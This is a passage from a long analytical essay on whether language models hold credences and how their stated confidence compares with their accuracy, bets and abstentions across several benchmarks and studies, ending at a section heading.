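Some philosophers think that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. This view, called interpretationism, doesn't require consciousness or a particular kind of internal state. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman state it in a 2025 paper that Smolin and Wilder quote, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) traces it to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider both internal representations and dispositions to act.

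An interpretationist would reply to Keeling and Street that if assuming a credence of 0.8 predicts what a model does, that is enough for the model to have that credence. But a clever enough interpreter can make almost any behaviour look rational. Smolin and Wilder note that a single number could encode any pattern of choices if the observer could freely decide how the number relates to the choices. They therefore allow only simple relations, in which a higher credence always makes the corresponding action more likely. With that restriction, the assumption that a model has a credence can turn out to be wrong.

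Sceptics can object that predicting a system well doesn't show how it works. Someone playing against a chess program may do well to assume that the program wants to protect its queen, even if nothing in it resembles a desire. Interpretationists would reply that having a desire just means being predictable in this way. Keeling and Street's question about mental states that cause behaviour would still be open, but an evaluator who wants to predict a system might not need an answer to it.

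### A model that writes "80%" and acts as if certain

The choice of account matters most when a model's words and actions conflict. Suppose a model writes "80%" next to "Idaho" and, in a separate conversation, stakes $99 to win $1 on that answer. If its credence were 0.8, its expected loss would be 0.2 × $99 − 0.8 × $1, or $19.

Suppose a model says it is 80% confident in an answer but accepts a bet on it that is worth taking only at a credence of 0.99 or more. If a credence is a disposition to bet, and the model is betting to make money, its credence is at least 0.99 and "80%" misreports it. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz 2025) describes a more extreme view, on which credences aren't mental states, just something theorists posit to explain behaviour. People often attribute that view to Ramsey and de Finetti, but Lennertz doubts that they held it.

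Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, instead hold that a credence is a belief about evidential probability, or how likely something is given the evidence. In their example, a fair coin is tossed to decide whether a second toss will use a coin with two heads or one with two tails. Someone who knows only this should give heads on the second toss a probability of ½, even though the chosen coin can land only one way. On their account, the model that wrote "80%" may have reported its credence accurately and then bet irrationally.

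That verdict depends on whether the model has a belief about probability. Buchanan and Dogramaci accept that such a belief requires the concept of chance, and they also hold that a credence has an essential causal connection to action. If "80%" never affected any of the model's choices, it wouldn't express a credence on their account either. They distinguish believing that something is likely from believing that it is likely on a particular body of evidence, and the second belief affects action only indirectly. A model could correctly work out that a set of documents supports "Idaho" to degree 0.8 without having that credence itself.

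Mathematical questions are awkward for this account. Lennertz discusses a case from the philosopher Jason Konek in which Amy knows that her package arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true. A perfectly rational person with her evidence would be certain one way or the other. Amy can't tell which, so a credence of about 0.5 seems reasonable, but she shouldn't believe that the evidential probability is 0.5. A model that is unsure of its own arithmetic is in a similar position. Lennertz replies that Amy can accept a probability of 0.5 as a guide to action without believing it. Such acceptance depends on context, so a model that accepted 0.8 when asked for a forecast might not accept it when offered a bet.

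An interpretationist would look for the combination of credence and desires that best predicts everything the model does. The model might have a credence of 0.8 and a strong liking for gambles, or a credence of 0.99 and a habit of sounding modest. More bets could help decide between these interpretations. If the model takes the $99 bet on answers it marks 80% but not on those it marks 60%, its numbers help predict its choices even though they are on the wrong scale.

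### Is a stated confidence just more text?

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) are blunter in their doubt about stated numbers. They write in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that if you ask a language model how confident it is, "the answer is more text". The model has learned from people's writing how they talk about being sure, which is different from learning how often they turn out to be right. All three are affiliated with the company Duo Dimensio, and their paper argues for using a different class of model in quantitative decisions.

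Vandeventer and colleagues' view that a model's words of confidence come from how people express confidence is plausible for a model that nobody has trained to state its own. But developers can train a model on its record of right and wrong answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans did this with GPT-3, labelling its answers with the share of similar problems it had got right. GPT-3 still stated its confidence in text, but what it stated came from its accuracy on those problems rather than from how people express confidence. Vandeventer and colleagues accept that calibration can be imposed from outside, for instance by adjusting a model's probabilities to fit a set of marked answers.

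The fact that a model's stated number is generated text also isn't enough to show that the model has no credence. A person who says "I'm 80% sure" learned the phrase from other people too, but we take it to express a credence because we think their state of mind led them to say 80 and not 50. For a model, we likewise need to ask what makes it write one number instead of another.

Good calibration doesn't show that a system's stated probabilities are its degrees of belief. A program could write "80%" after every geography answer and "60%" after every history answer because those are the shares it usually gets right. It would be perfectly calibrated, and its numbers would even help separate right answers from wrong ones across the two subjects. But it would write "80%" whether its answer to a geography question was "Idaho" or "Ohio", so the number can't be its degree of belief in that particular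 answer. An evaluator could detect this by substituting a wrong answer and checking whether the number changes.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that models' words have no literal meaning because models lack the intentions that meaning requires. If this is right, a model's "80%" is neither a true report nor a false one. It could still be useful, just as a thermometer reading is useful although the thermometer doesn't mean anything by it.

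### What would count against the sceptic

If the number a model states is only a learned phrase, there is no particular reason for it to match the model's other behaviour. Three kinds of observation would therefore count against the sceptic.

First, a model's stated numbers should predict its choices. A model that writes "80%" for one answer and "60%" for another should be willing to risk more on the first to win the same prize. It needn't start refusing bets on the first answer at exactly 4 to 1, because nobody knows how much it values the prize. The number and the choice should come from separate conversations, as in Yamin and colleagues' tests.

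The numbers should also be consistent with one another. A model that gives "the hall of fame is in Idaho" 80% should give "it isn't in Idaho" about 20%, and "it is in Idaho or Texas" at least 80%. And the numbers should stay about the same when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning.

The numbers must also vary from question to question, and the model's choices must vary with them, because a model that wrote "50%" for everything would give the same answer under any rewording and give a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. New questions and payoffs would help, since developers could train a model to pass a familiar test. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments about events in the world, a single inferred degree of belief predicted the most capable models' decisions well, even for kinds of prompt that the method hadn't been fitted to.

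Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. For a sceptic who thinks a credence must be an internal cause of behaviour, the most telling experiment would be the one Herrmann and Levinstein recommend for testing whether a model uses an internal representation. Researchers would identify something in the model's internal activity that might be its credence, raise or lower it, and check whether the stated number and the bets moved together. If only the stated number moved, the sceptic would have good reason to regard it as just text.

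## How well stated probabilities match accuracy

Evaluators can compare a model's stated probabilities with its accuracy whether or not it has credences. In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues published ConfidenceBench, which makes this comparison for 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It has 200 four-choice questions, which the first author wrote by hand and the team kept private so that no model could have trained on them. Each model answered the whole set three times and gave the probability that each answer was right as a whole number from 0 to 100. The team told the models in the prompt that 50 meant a coin flip and 25 a random guess.

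The questions are divided into four groups of 50. Spatial questions ask, for example, where a marble is after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table. Mathematical questions need several exact steps, and word-lookup questions ask for a particular word in a well-known book. "Unknowable" questions ask for things like the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026, and a model should admit that it is guessing.

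| System | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, but Claude Opus 4.6 had a very slightly better Brier score before rounding. The two are effectively tied, since their scores varied by 0.006 and 0.012 from run to run. That variation doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. With only 200 questions, an accuracy of 76% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

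Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse than any other model, including older Google models. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they were only weakly related to whether its answers were right.

### What counts as a bad score

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with someone who guesses at random and always says 25%, for an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. But the comparison is a strange one for a model that is right much more than a quarter of the time. If Claude Opus 4.6 had given the same answers and always said 25%, it would have scored about 0.44.

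A fairer comparison is with a model that gives the same answers but always states its overall accuracy, a, as its confidence, which would score a(1 − a). Of the five models, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is clearly worse than this baseline, scoring 0.367 against 0.247. Claude Sonnet 4 is slightly worse (0.251 against 0.244), Gemini 2.5 Pro is level, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash do better.

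The human score comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. It gives some idea of how hard the questions are, but it can't support a general claim that models match people.

Refusals also affect the ranking. GPT-5 Nano failed to give a usable answer 18.7% of the time. Refusals were most common on word-lookup questions, mostly because models declined to reproduce copyrighted text. The scoring treats each refusal as a random answer given with 25% confidence, which has an average penalty of 0.1875. A model that would have answered with 90% confidence and been right half the time would have had an average penalty of 0.41, so refusing over copyright could have made it look better calibrated.

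The stronger models were underconfident on the unknowable questions. They usually gave a probability of 25% but were right far more often, perhaps because some options were more typical than others and so easier to guess. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four groups.

### Splitting the Brier score into its parts

The Brier score mixes how good a model's probabilities are with how often it is right. In 1973 Allan Murphy, the meteorologist, found a way to separate them. Group the answers by stated probability. For each group, let w be its share of all answers, p the stated probability and o the share that is right, and let ō be the share of all answers that is right. Then:

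Brier score = Σ w(p − o)² − Σ w(o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first sum is the calibration term, which is zero when each group's accuracy matches its stated probability. The second is the resolution, which measures how far the groups differ in accuracy. It is subtracted so that a model that separates its right answers from its wrong ones gets a lower (better) score. The last term, the base-rate uncertainty, depends only on overall accuracy and is largest when half the answers are right.

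The first row below shows the model from the beginning. It gave 90% to five answers, of which four were right, and 60% to another five, of which two were right. Each of the other two models gives every answer the same probability.

| Model | Calibration term | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 0.9 or 0.6, right 60% of the time | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.240 | 0.225 |
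| Always says 0.6, right 60% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Always says 0.8, right 95% of the time | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.070 |

The third model has by far the best (lowest) score because it rarely makes mistakes. However, its stated confidence differs from its accuracy by 15 points and doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

The same thing happens in ConfidenceBench. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76.0% of the time, which gives a base-rate uncertainty of 0.182. Its stated probabilities reduced this to 0.103, an improvement of 0.079. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made fewer mistakes, so it started from 0.143 and improved by only 0.040 to reach the same score. The human tester improved by 0.103, more than either model. The ECE is also lower for Claude (0.059) than for Gemini (0.115) when calculated by smoothing the data instead of binning it. Someone who needs a model to flag its own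 doubtful answers therefore has reason to prefer Claude, but Gemini would be preferable if every answer will be used.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies Murphy's formula to several kinds of self-rating by language models. The models' confidence ratings had reasonable resolution but a high calibration term. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor resolution. If answers rated 90% are right 70% of the time, a user with enough graded answers can read "90%" as 70%. But if the model gives every answer the same number, relabelling can't separate good answers from bad ones. Ratings of effort did better than ratings of confidence on both terms. Some ratings that have little to do with success, such as pleasantness, also had a lower calibration term than confidence, but only because their values were closer to the average.

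### Forecasts of world events

KalshiBench tests forecasting, so its probabilities are about events in the world rather than whether a model's own answers are right. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) took 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade on the outcomes of sports, politics and other events. All were settled after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff of the five models tested, and 40% of the outcomes were "yes". Even an ideal forecaster would be unsure about many of these questions, whereas a good enough model could know the answer to a quiz question for certain.

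In the December 2025 results, the ECE ranges from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Giving every question the base rate of 40% as its probability would produce a Brier score of 0.24. Nel reports that only Claude beat this score, with 0.227. The other four models scored between 0.339 and 0.433.

Most of these numbers are probably wrong because of the prompt. It asked each model to answer yes or no and then give its confidence that the answer was "yes". A model that was 90% sure of "no" should therefore have written 10. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times, but only one of its 300 confidence ratings was below 50. It must have been giving its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, so the scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes".

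| Model | Answered "no" | Numbers below 50 | Published ECE | Average confidence in chosen answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% |

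Claude is the only model whose numbers fit the question in the prompt, and it has by far the lowest ECE. The averages in the fifth column measure confidence in the chosen answer whichever way a model read the prompt, because numbers below 50 are flipped, so that 20 counts as 80. The averages match Nel's more detailed figures only with this flip. All five models are still overconfident, by 4.5 points for Claude, 14.8 for GPT-5.2 and 16.0 for Qwen, which has the largest gap.

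The most alarming result comes from the same mistake. The 33.7% reported as GPT-5.2's accuracy on forecasts made with at least 90% confidence is actually the share of those questions that ended in "yes". Another of Nel's figures implies that about 72% of the answers GPT-5.2 gave with more than 90% confidence were right. This is still poor, and at that level of confidence all five models were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time.

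A rough recalculation from the flipped numbers gives GPT-5.2 a Brier score of about 0.25, slightly worse than the base rate, and DeepSeek a score of about 0.22, which would beat the base rate. So Claude may have led, and been the only model to beat the base rate, largely because it answered the question as written.

### Whether more reasoning helps

The two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning, the working a model writes before it answers, improves calibration. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort and concluded that more effort broadly goes with better calibration. Nel found that extended reasoning made calibration worse.

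| GPT-5 effort | Brier score (spread over runs) | ECE (spread over runs) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.141 (0.016) | 0.078 (0.027) | 74.9% |
| Standard | 0.117 (0.006) | 0.067 (0.010) | 76.6% |
| High | 0.121 (0.010) | 0.076 (0.019) | 75.8% |

GPT-5's Brier score is worst at low effort, but no better at high effort than at standard. The ECE hardly changes, and the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. If effort helped at all, it mostly helped GPT-5's stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. These probabilities improved on its base-rate uncertainty by 0.047 at low effort and by 0.062 at standard and high effort.

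Nel compared GPT-5.2 with other companies' models rather than with GPT-5.2 at a lower level of effort, so differences in training could explain any gap. He describes two of the other models as reasoning-enhanced too. His data don't test his suggestion that long reasoning may add arguments for a model's first guess, though that could happen. Once the numbers are flipped, there is no sign that GPT-5.2 was unusually bad.

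So far, therefore, one weak result favours reasoning and there is no good evidence against it. The effect could still differ between the two kinds of question. More reasoning can correct an arithmetic mistake, but it can't reveal the score of next week's match, so extra arguments about the match might raise confidence without raising accuracy.

To find out, researchers would need to run one model at several levels of effort on both kinds of question, always ask for the probability that its own answer is right, and report calibration and resolution separately. They would also need to separate the effect of effort on the answer from its effect on the stated probability. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that a reasoning model writes its reasoning, then its answer, then its confidence, and that each part depends on what came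 before. More effort can therefore change both the answer and the stated probability. An experimenter could hold the answer fixed, attach short or long reasoning to it, and see whether the stated probability changes.

Asking a model for its confidence twice would also help. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the confidence a model states before reasoning, when it has only the question to go on, from the confidence it states afterwards. If reasoning makes a model more confident in its first guess, its stated confidence should rise even on questions it gets wrong.

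### Humanity's Last Exam

The longest public record of stated confidence comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Models give an answer and their confidence in it from 0% to 100%, following a prompt reproduced in a UK government implementation also called *Humanity's Last Exam*. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard ranks models by accuracy and gives a calibration error for most of them. This error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, so large gaps count for more than they do in the ECE. For example, gaps of 0.1 and 0.2 in two groups of equal size give an ECE of 0.15 and a root-mean-square error of about 0.158.

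The February figures below come from the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which copies the leaderboard, and the May figures come from a later version of the article. The last two rows show the top of the leaderboard on 24 November 2026. The final column is 100 minus the model's accuracy, which is the error it would have if it gave the same answers but always stated 100% confidence.

| System | Date in 2026 | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
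|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | February | 5.68% | 83 | 94 |
| Kimi K2.5 | February | 24.37% | 67 | 76 |
| GPT-5 Pro | February | 31.64% | 49 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 34.44% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | May | 44.32% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | May | 46.44% | 51 | 54 |
| Second place | November | 46.50% | 20 | 54 |
| First place | November | 54.80% | 39 | 45 |

When the test came out in early 2025, models typically had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80. Errors have fallen a lot since then, but partly because the gap between full confidence and a model's accuracy shrinks as accuracy rises. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error of 51 is almost what it would get if it claimed certainty on every answer. Of the top two systems, the less accurate one trails by about 8 points but has about half the calibration error, at 20. That is the clearest sign on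 the leaderboard that a model can answer questions this hard without being wildly overconfident.

The way the questions were chosen makes models look worse. The test includes a question that needs an exact answer only if several leading models got it wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence, and someone builds a test from the 200 it got wrong. On that test, its accuracy is zero and its calibration error is 80 points. Later models weren't used to select the questions, but they probably make some of the same mistakes as earlier ones.

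Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong, so it looks overconfident. The Center for AI Safety has since released HLE-Rolling, a regularly corrected version, and updated it on 17 September 2026 with some harder questions, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

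### The effect of post-training

Post-training can make calibration worse or better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Sanyam Kapoor and others as evidence that training on human feedback distorts a model's internal probabilities. Nel suspects that people rate hedged replies as less helpful, which would teach models to sound sure. Neither study measured the same model's stated confidence before and after such training, so neither shows how much of today's overconfidence comes from it.

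There is better evidence that developers can train away some of this overconfidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a training stage that rewards justified confidence and penalises confident mistakes. The reward applies only after the model has finished reasoning, to avoid disturbing how it reaches its answers. After this training, the model tended to be uncertain when it was wrong, and its reasoning was no less accurate. The size of the improvement varied between question sets.

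Giving right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones is more useful than making the model sound less sure about everything. Subtracting 20 points from every probability can improve calibration, but it leaves right and wrong answers just as hard to tell apart. A developer who trained only for a low ECE might get a model that states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. *CALIBER* therefore reports the ECE, the Brier score and the AUROC together.

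The April 2026 training study also examined the model's internal activity and concluded that the signal was already there after pretraining, and that the new training mainly improved how the model turned it into a written number. If so, the stated confidence was more than a learned phrase, though the signal behind it might not be a degree of belief.

Developers could publish such measurements in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, instead summarises how often the model answers factual questions without looking anything up. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. Stated probabilities would help to show whether the model's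 credences had changed or only its threshold for answering. The card's table of contents lists sections on factual hallucinations and other aspects of honesty, but none on the calibration of stated probabilities. In November, the Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard marked Claude Sonnet 5.5 as new and listed its accuracy as 46.12%, but also gave no calibration error.

### New subjects and long tasks

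A model can be well calibrated on average and still make large errors in particular subjects. Suppose a model always says 80% and is right on 95% of geography questions and 65% of history questions. On an equal mix of the two it is perfectly calibrated, but its stated probabilities are 15 points too high for history. ConfidenceBench found a similar pattern in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions and slightly underconfident on unknowable ones.

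How well a model's stated probabilities match its accuracy depends heavily on the questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench, with ECEs of 0.069 and 0.086, but had calibration errors of 46 and 51 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Part of the difference comes from how the two tests calculate the error and from the exam's use of questions that earlier models had failed. Even so, someone who had seen only the ConfidenceBench results would not have expected errors nearly that large. Vandeventer and colleagues also write that a model's judgement of itself gets worse when the questions differ from those on which it did well. A hospital or law firm would need to mark a few hundred answers to its own questions before trusting a model's stated probabilities.

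Increasing model size may not fix poor calibration. *Beyond Confidence* found that larger models had a smaller gap between confidence and performance on standard tasks, but even the largest models remained badly calibrated on hard tasks.

These tests also use short questions with one right answer, and ConfidenceBench is entirely multiple-choice and in English. Much of the work people now give AI systems takes many steps and produces something long, such as a program or a report. A single probability that a 30-page report is "right" means little until someone decides which mistakes would count, and it doesn't show which pages to check. The system could give a probability for each claim instead, but claims based on the same misread source will be wrong together. An evaluator would then have far fewer independent results than claims, and would need many reports to tell whether claims given a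 90% probability were right about 90% of the time.

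## Whether stated probabilities match choices and bets

A model's stated probabilities can be accurate without affecting what it does. Someone who lets a model act for them needs to know whether it acts differently when it gives a diagnosis a 20% probability than when it gives one 80%. Yamin and colleagues tested this on four medical tasks, so their results concern facts about patients rather than the models' own answers.

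Two of the tasks used real records, on structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two, on fever and crying in children, used cases from probability networks that a paediatrics specialist built. The models were GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model judged 200 cases per task and repeated each case five times. The models stated their probabilities and made their decisions in separate conversations. For each decision, they could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

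### Two tests of a stated probability

Let p be the stated probability, a the action and θ the truth, which is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not. The leftover-information test requires that:

P(θ = 1 | p, a) = P(θ = 1 | p)

In words, once we know the number, learning the action shouldn't help us guess whether the patient is ill.

The direction test requires choices to shift one way as the model's stated probability, p, rises. With only two actions, this means the model never becomes less likely to diagnose the condition as p rises. A third action, declining to decide, makes the test harder to define because it can replace either of the other two. Yamin and colleagues therefore give each action a value d between 0 and 1, which represents how much more the action is worth when the patient is ill than when the patient is well.

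Suppose d is 1 for diagnosing, 0.5 for declining and 0 for ruling out. If a model chooses these 10%, 30% and 60% of the time when p is near 0.2, its average d is 0.1 + 0.15, or 0.25. If the shares are 30%, 40% and 30% when p is near 0.4, the average rises to 0.5, so the model passes the test between those two points. Nobody knows the model's actual values, so the researchers sort the cases into five groups by p and search for the values that make the smallest rise between neighbouring groups as large as possible. If the average still falls somewhere, no set of values can explain the choices.

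All 16 pairings of a model and a task failed the leftover-information test. To measure how much information was missing from the stated probability, the researchers trained one program to predict the patient's condition from that probability alone and another to predict it from both the probability and the action.

| Model | Average cut in prediction error from adding the action | Tasks with a clear pass on direction |
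|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

Adding the action clearly reduced the error in only eight of the 16 pairings, so many of the failures are too small to matter much in practice. The exceptions are Llama on diabetes, where it cut the error by about 30%, and heart disease, where the average cut across models was 16%. In the test of direction, nine pairings clearly passed, six were too close to call, and one, Llama on fever, failed.

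A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. Llama's choices about crying children had the clearest upward trend of any pairing, but its actions also carried a great deal of information that its stated probabilities left out, more than in any other pairing.

Rounding alone can make a model's actions more informative than its stated probabilities. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.27 that each patient in one group is ill and 0.33 for each patient in another, but writes "30%" for both groups and treats anyone above 0.3. If its credences are accurate, 33% of the treated patients are ill and 27% of the untreated, so treatment predicts illness even among patients with the same stated probability. Random variation between two conversations can have the same effect. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't remove the failures, because it can't separate patients who were all marked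 30%.

Yamin and colleagues also tried telling the models in the prompt that they would be scored by squared error, which rewards honest reporting. The probabilities stated by GPT-5 and DeepSeek changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original question. Llama's changed considerably more.

### One number behind sixteen answers

The leftover-information test can show that a stated probability omits something, but an evaluator may care more about how much of a model's behaviour the probability predicts. Smolin and Wilder measured this in September 2026. Wilder also co-wrote the diagnosis study, so the two studies aren't fully independent. Their questions again concerned facts about the world: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment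 produced the higher average result.

They took 500 cases in each domain and put 16 prompts about each case to nine models. One prompt asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a rating on a five-step scale, and thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision. They then inferred a single hidden number z for each case, between 0 and 1, and assumed that the chance P of a "yes" decision depends on it as follows:

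ln(P/(1 − P)) = α + β × ln(z/(1 − z)), with β above 0

Each side of the equation contains the logarithm of some odds. Together, α and β set the value of z at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β alone sets how sharply it switches. If the switch is at z = 0.2, then at z = 0.4 a model with β = 1 says yes 73% of the time and one with β = 5 says yes 99% of the time. Smolin and Wilder found that strong models came closer to a sharp threshold, while weak ones changed their choices gradually and noisily.

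Twelve of the thirteen decisions came in matched sets of three, which put the same choice in different words. Each set has a number r, and a system that maximises its expected score should say yes whenever its credence p is above 1/(r + 1). With r = 4, the three versions are:

| Version | Instruction | Condition for saying yes |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Say yes if the probability is above 20% | p > 0.2 |
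| Bet | Win 4 points if the event happens, lose 1 if it doesn't | 4p − (1 − p) > 0, so p > 0.2 |
| Error costs | A wrong "no" costs 4 times as much as a wrong "yes" | 4p > 1 − p, so p > 0.2 |

A model with a credence of 0.3 should say yes all three times. For example, its expected gain from the bet is 4 × 0.3 − 0.7 = 0.5 points. The other sets used r = 2, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 10% and 5%.

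Smolin and Wilder used a model's probability judgements to predict its decisions in new cases, and its decisions to predict its probability judgements. They measured how often the predictions ranked two cases in the right order, where chance is 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one, or a more flexible curve, didn't noticeably improve the predictions, so there was little sign that the models' replies depended on a second factor.

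For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other replies combined, measured as improvement over chance. For example, if chance is 0.50, the full set of replies scores 0.90 and the stated probability alone scores 0.87, the share is 0.37/0.40, or about 92%. An evaluator who can ask a strong model only one question therefore loses little predictive power by asking for a probability. For weaker models, the stated probability was much less predictive.

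These results are compatible with the failures in the diagnosis study, because a stated probability can contain most of the information about what a model will do and still omit enough for a statistical test to detect.

### The same choice framed as a bet

In the matched sets, weaker models also often required more confidence when a decision was worded as a bet than when the equivalent decision was given with a stated threshold or error costs. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder compared closely, showed little of this tendency and came closest to the thresholds in its instructions.

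Suppose a weak model says yes at credences above 0.2 when the prompt states a threshold, but takes the equivalent bet only at credences above 0.35. If its credence is 0.3, it will refuse the bet, and an evaluator who took the refusal at face value would wrongly conclude that its credence was below 0.2. The refusal might reflect caution about risk, as Smolin and Wilder point out, and caution needn't be irrational. But anyone who wants to infer a weak model's credences from its bets should first compare those bets with its choices in other wordings.

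Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found a much larger mismatch in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, later retitled *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They asked seven models for the probability of events on the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them the market's probability and asked them to bet. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old.

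The researchers checked whether each bet was on the side with the better expected return, given the model's own probability. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 60% and the market gives it 70%. A ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 70 cents but is worth 60 cents by the model's estimate, while the opposite ticket costs 30 cents and is worth 40. The model should therefore bet against the event, even though it rates the event as more likely than not. No model bet on the right side more than 79% of the time in any setting, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not.

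The models may have had trouble with the task itself. A model that bets on whichever outcome it considers more likely would buy the 70-cent ticket and lose 10 cents on average. Pal and colleagues checked that most of the models could bet correctly in artificial cases such as a fair coin toss, but those cases don't require a model to compare its own estimate with a market's.

Seeing the market price could also have changed the models' credences, which is the interference problem that Rabinowicz and Eriksson raised for human bettors. The models stated their probabilities before seeing the price and bet after seeing it, in response to a prompt which stressed that the market was fair. A sensible forecaster who starts at 60% and learns that the price in a well-informed market implies 70% might well move towards 70%. Each model's betting directions were highly correlated across the different goals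 it was told to maximise, so the bets followed some pattern that the earlier probabilities didn't capture. Asking for a second probability after showing the price would help to distinguish whether a model had changed its credence or failed to act on it.

### Answering or abstaining

The simplest choice to study when measuring a model's confidence in its own answer is whether it gives that answer or abstains. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They turned SimpleQA's factual questions into four-way multiple choice and first had each model answer without the option to abstain.

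The researchers measured the model's confidence in two ways. The first was the token probability of the chosen answer, adjusted to fit the model's accuracy on other questions. For the second, they showed the model its own answer in a separate prompt and asked it to pick one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the range from 0 to 1. They then asked the same 1,000 questions again with abstention as a fifth option.

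GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its adjusted token probability predicted these abstentions far better than the question's difficulty, its wording or how easy it was to find relevant information. An increase of 0.1 in confidence made abstaining about 12 percentage points less likely, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 0.77. In all four models, stated confidence also helped to predict abstention after the researchers accounted for token probabilities.

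GPT-4o did not choose very well which questions to skip, though. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them and 69.1% of those it chose to answer. Assuming it would have given the same answers as before, about 60% of those it withheld would have been right. The prompt may have contributed because it falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option.

Kumaran (2026) followed this up in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, using four models that don't reason before answering. Each model answered a question, reported its confidence and then decided whether to give a user the answer or abstain. The reported confidence was more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right. If this holds generally, a stated probability predicts what a model will do better than it predicts whether the model is correct,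 and an evaluator can't infer one from the other.

#### Changing the confidence inside a model

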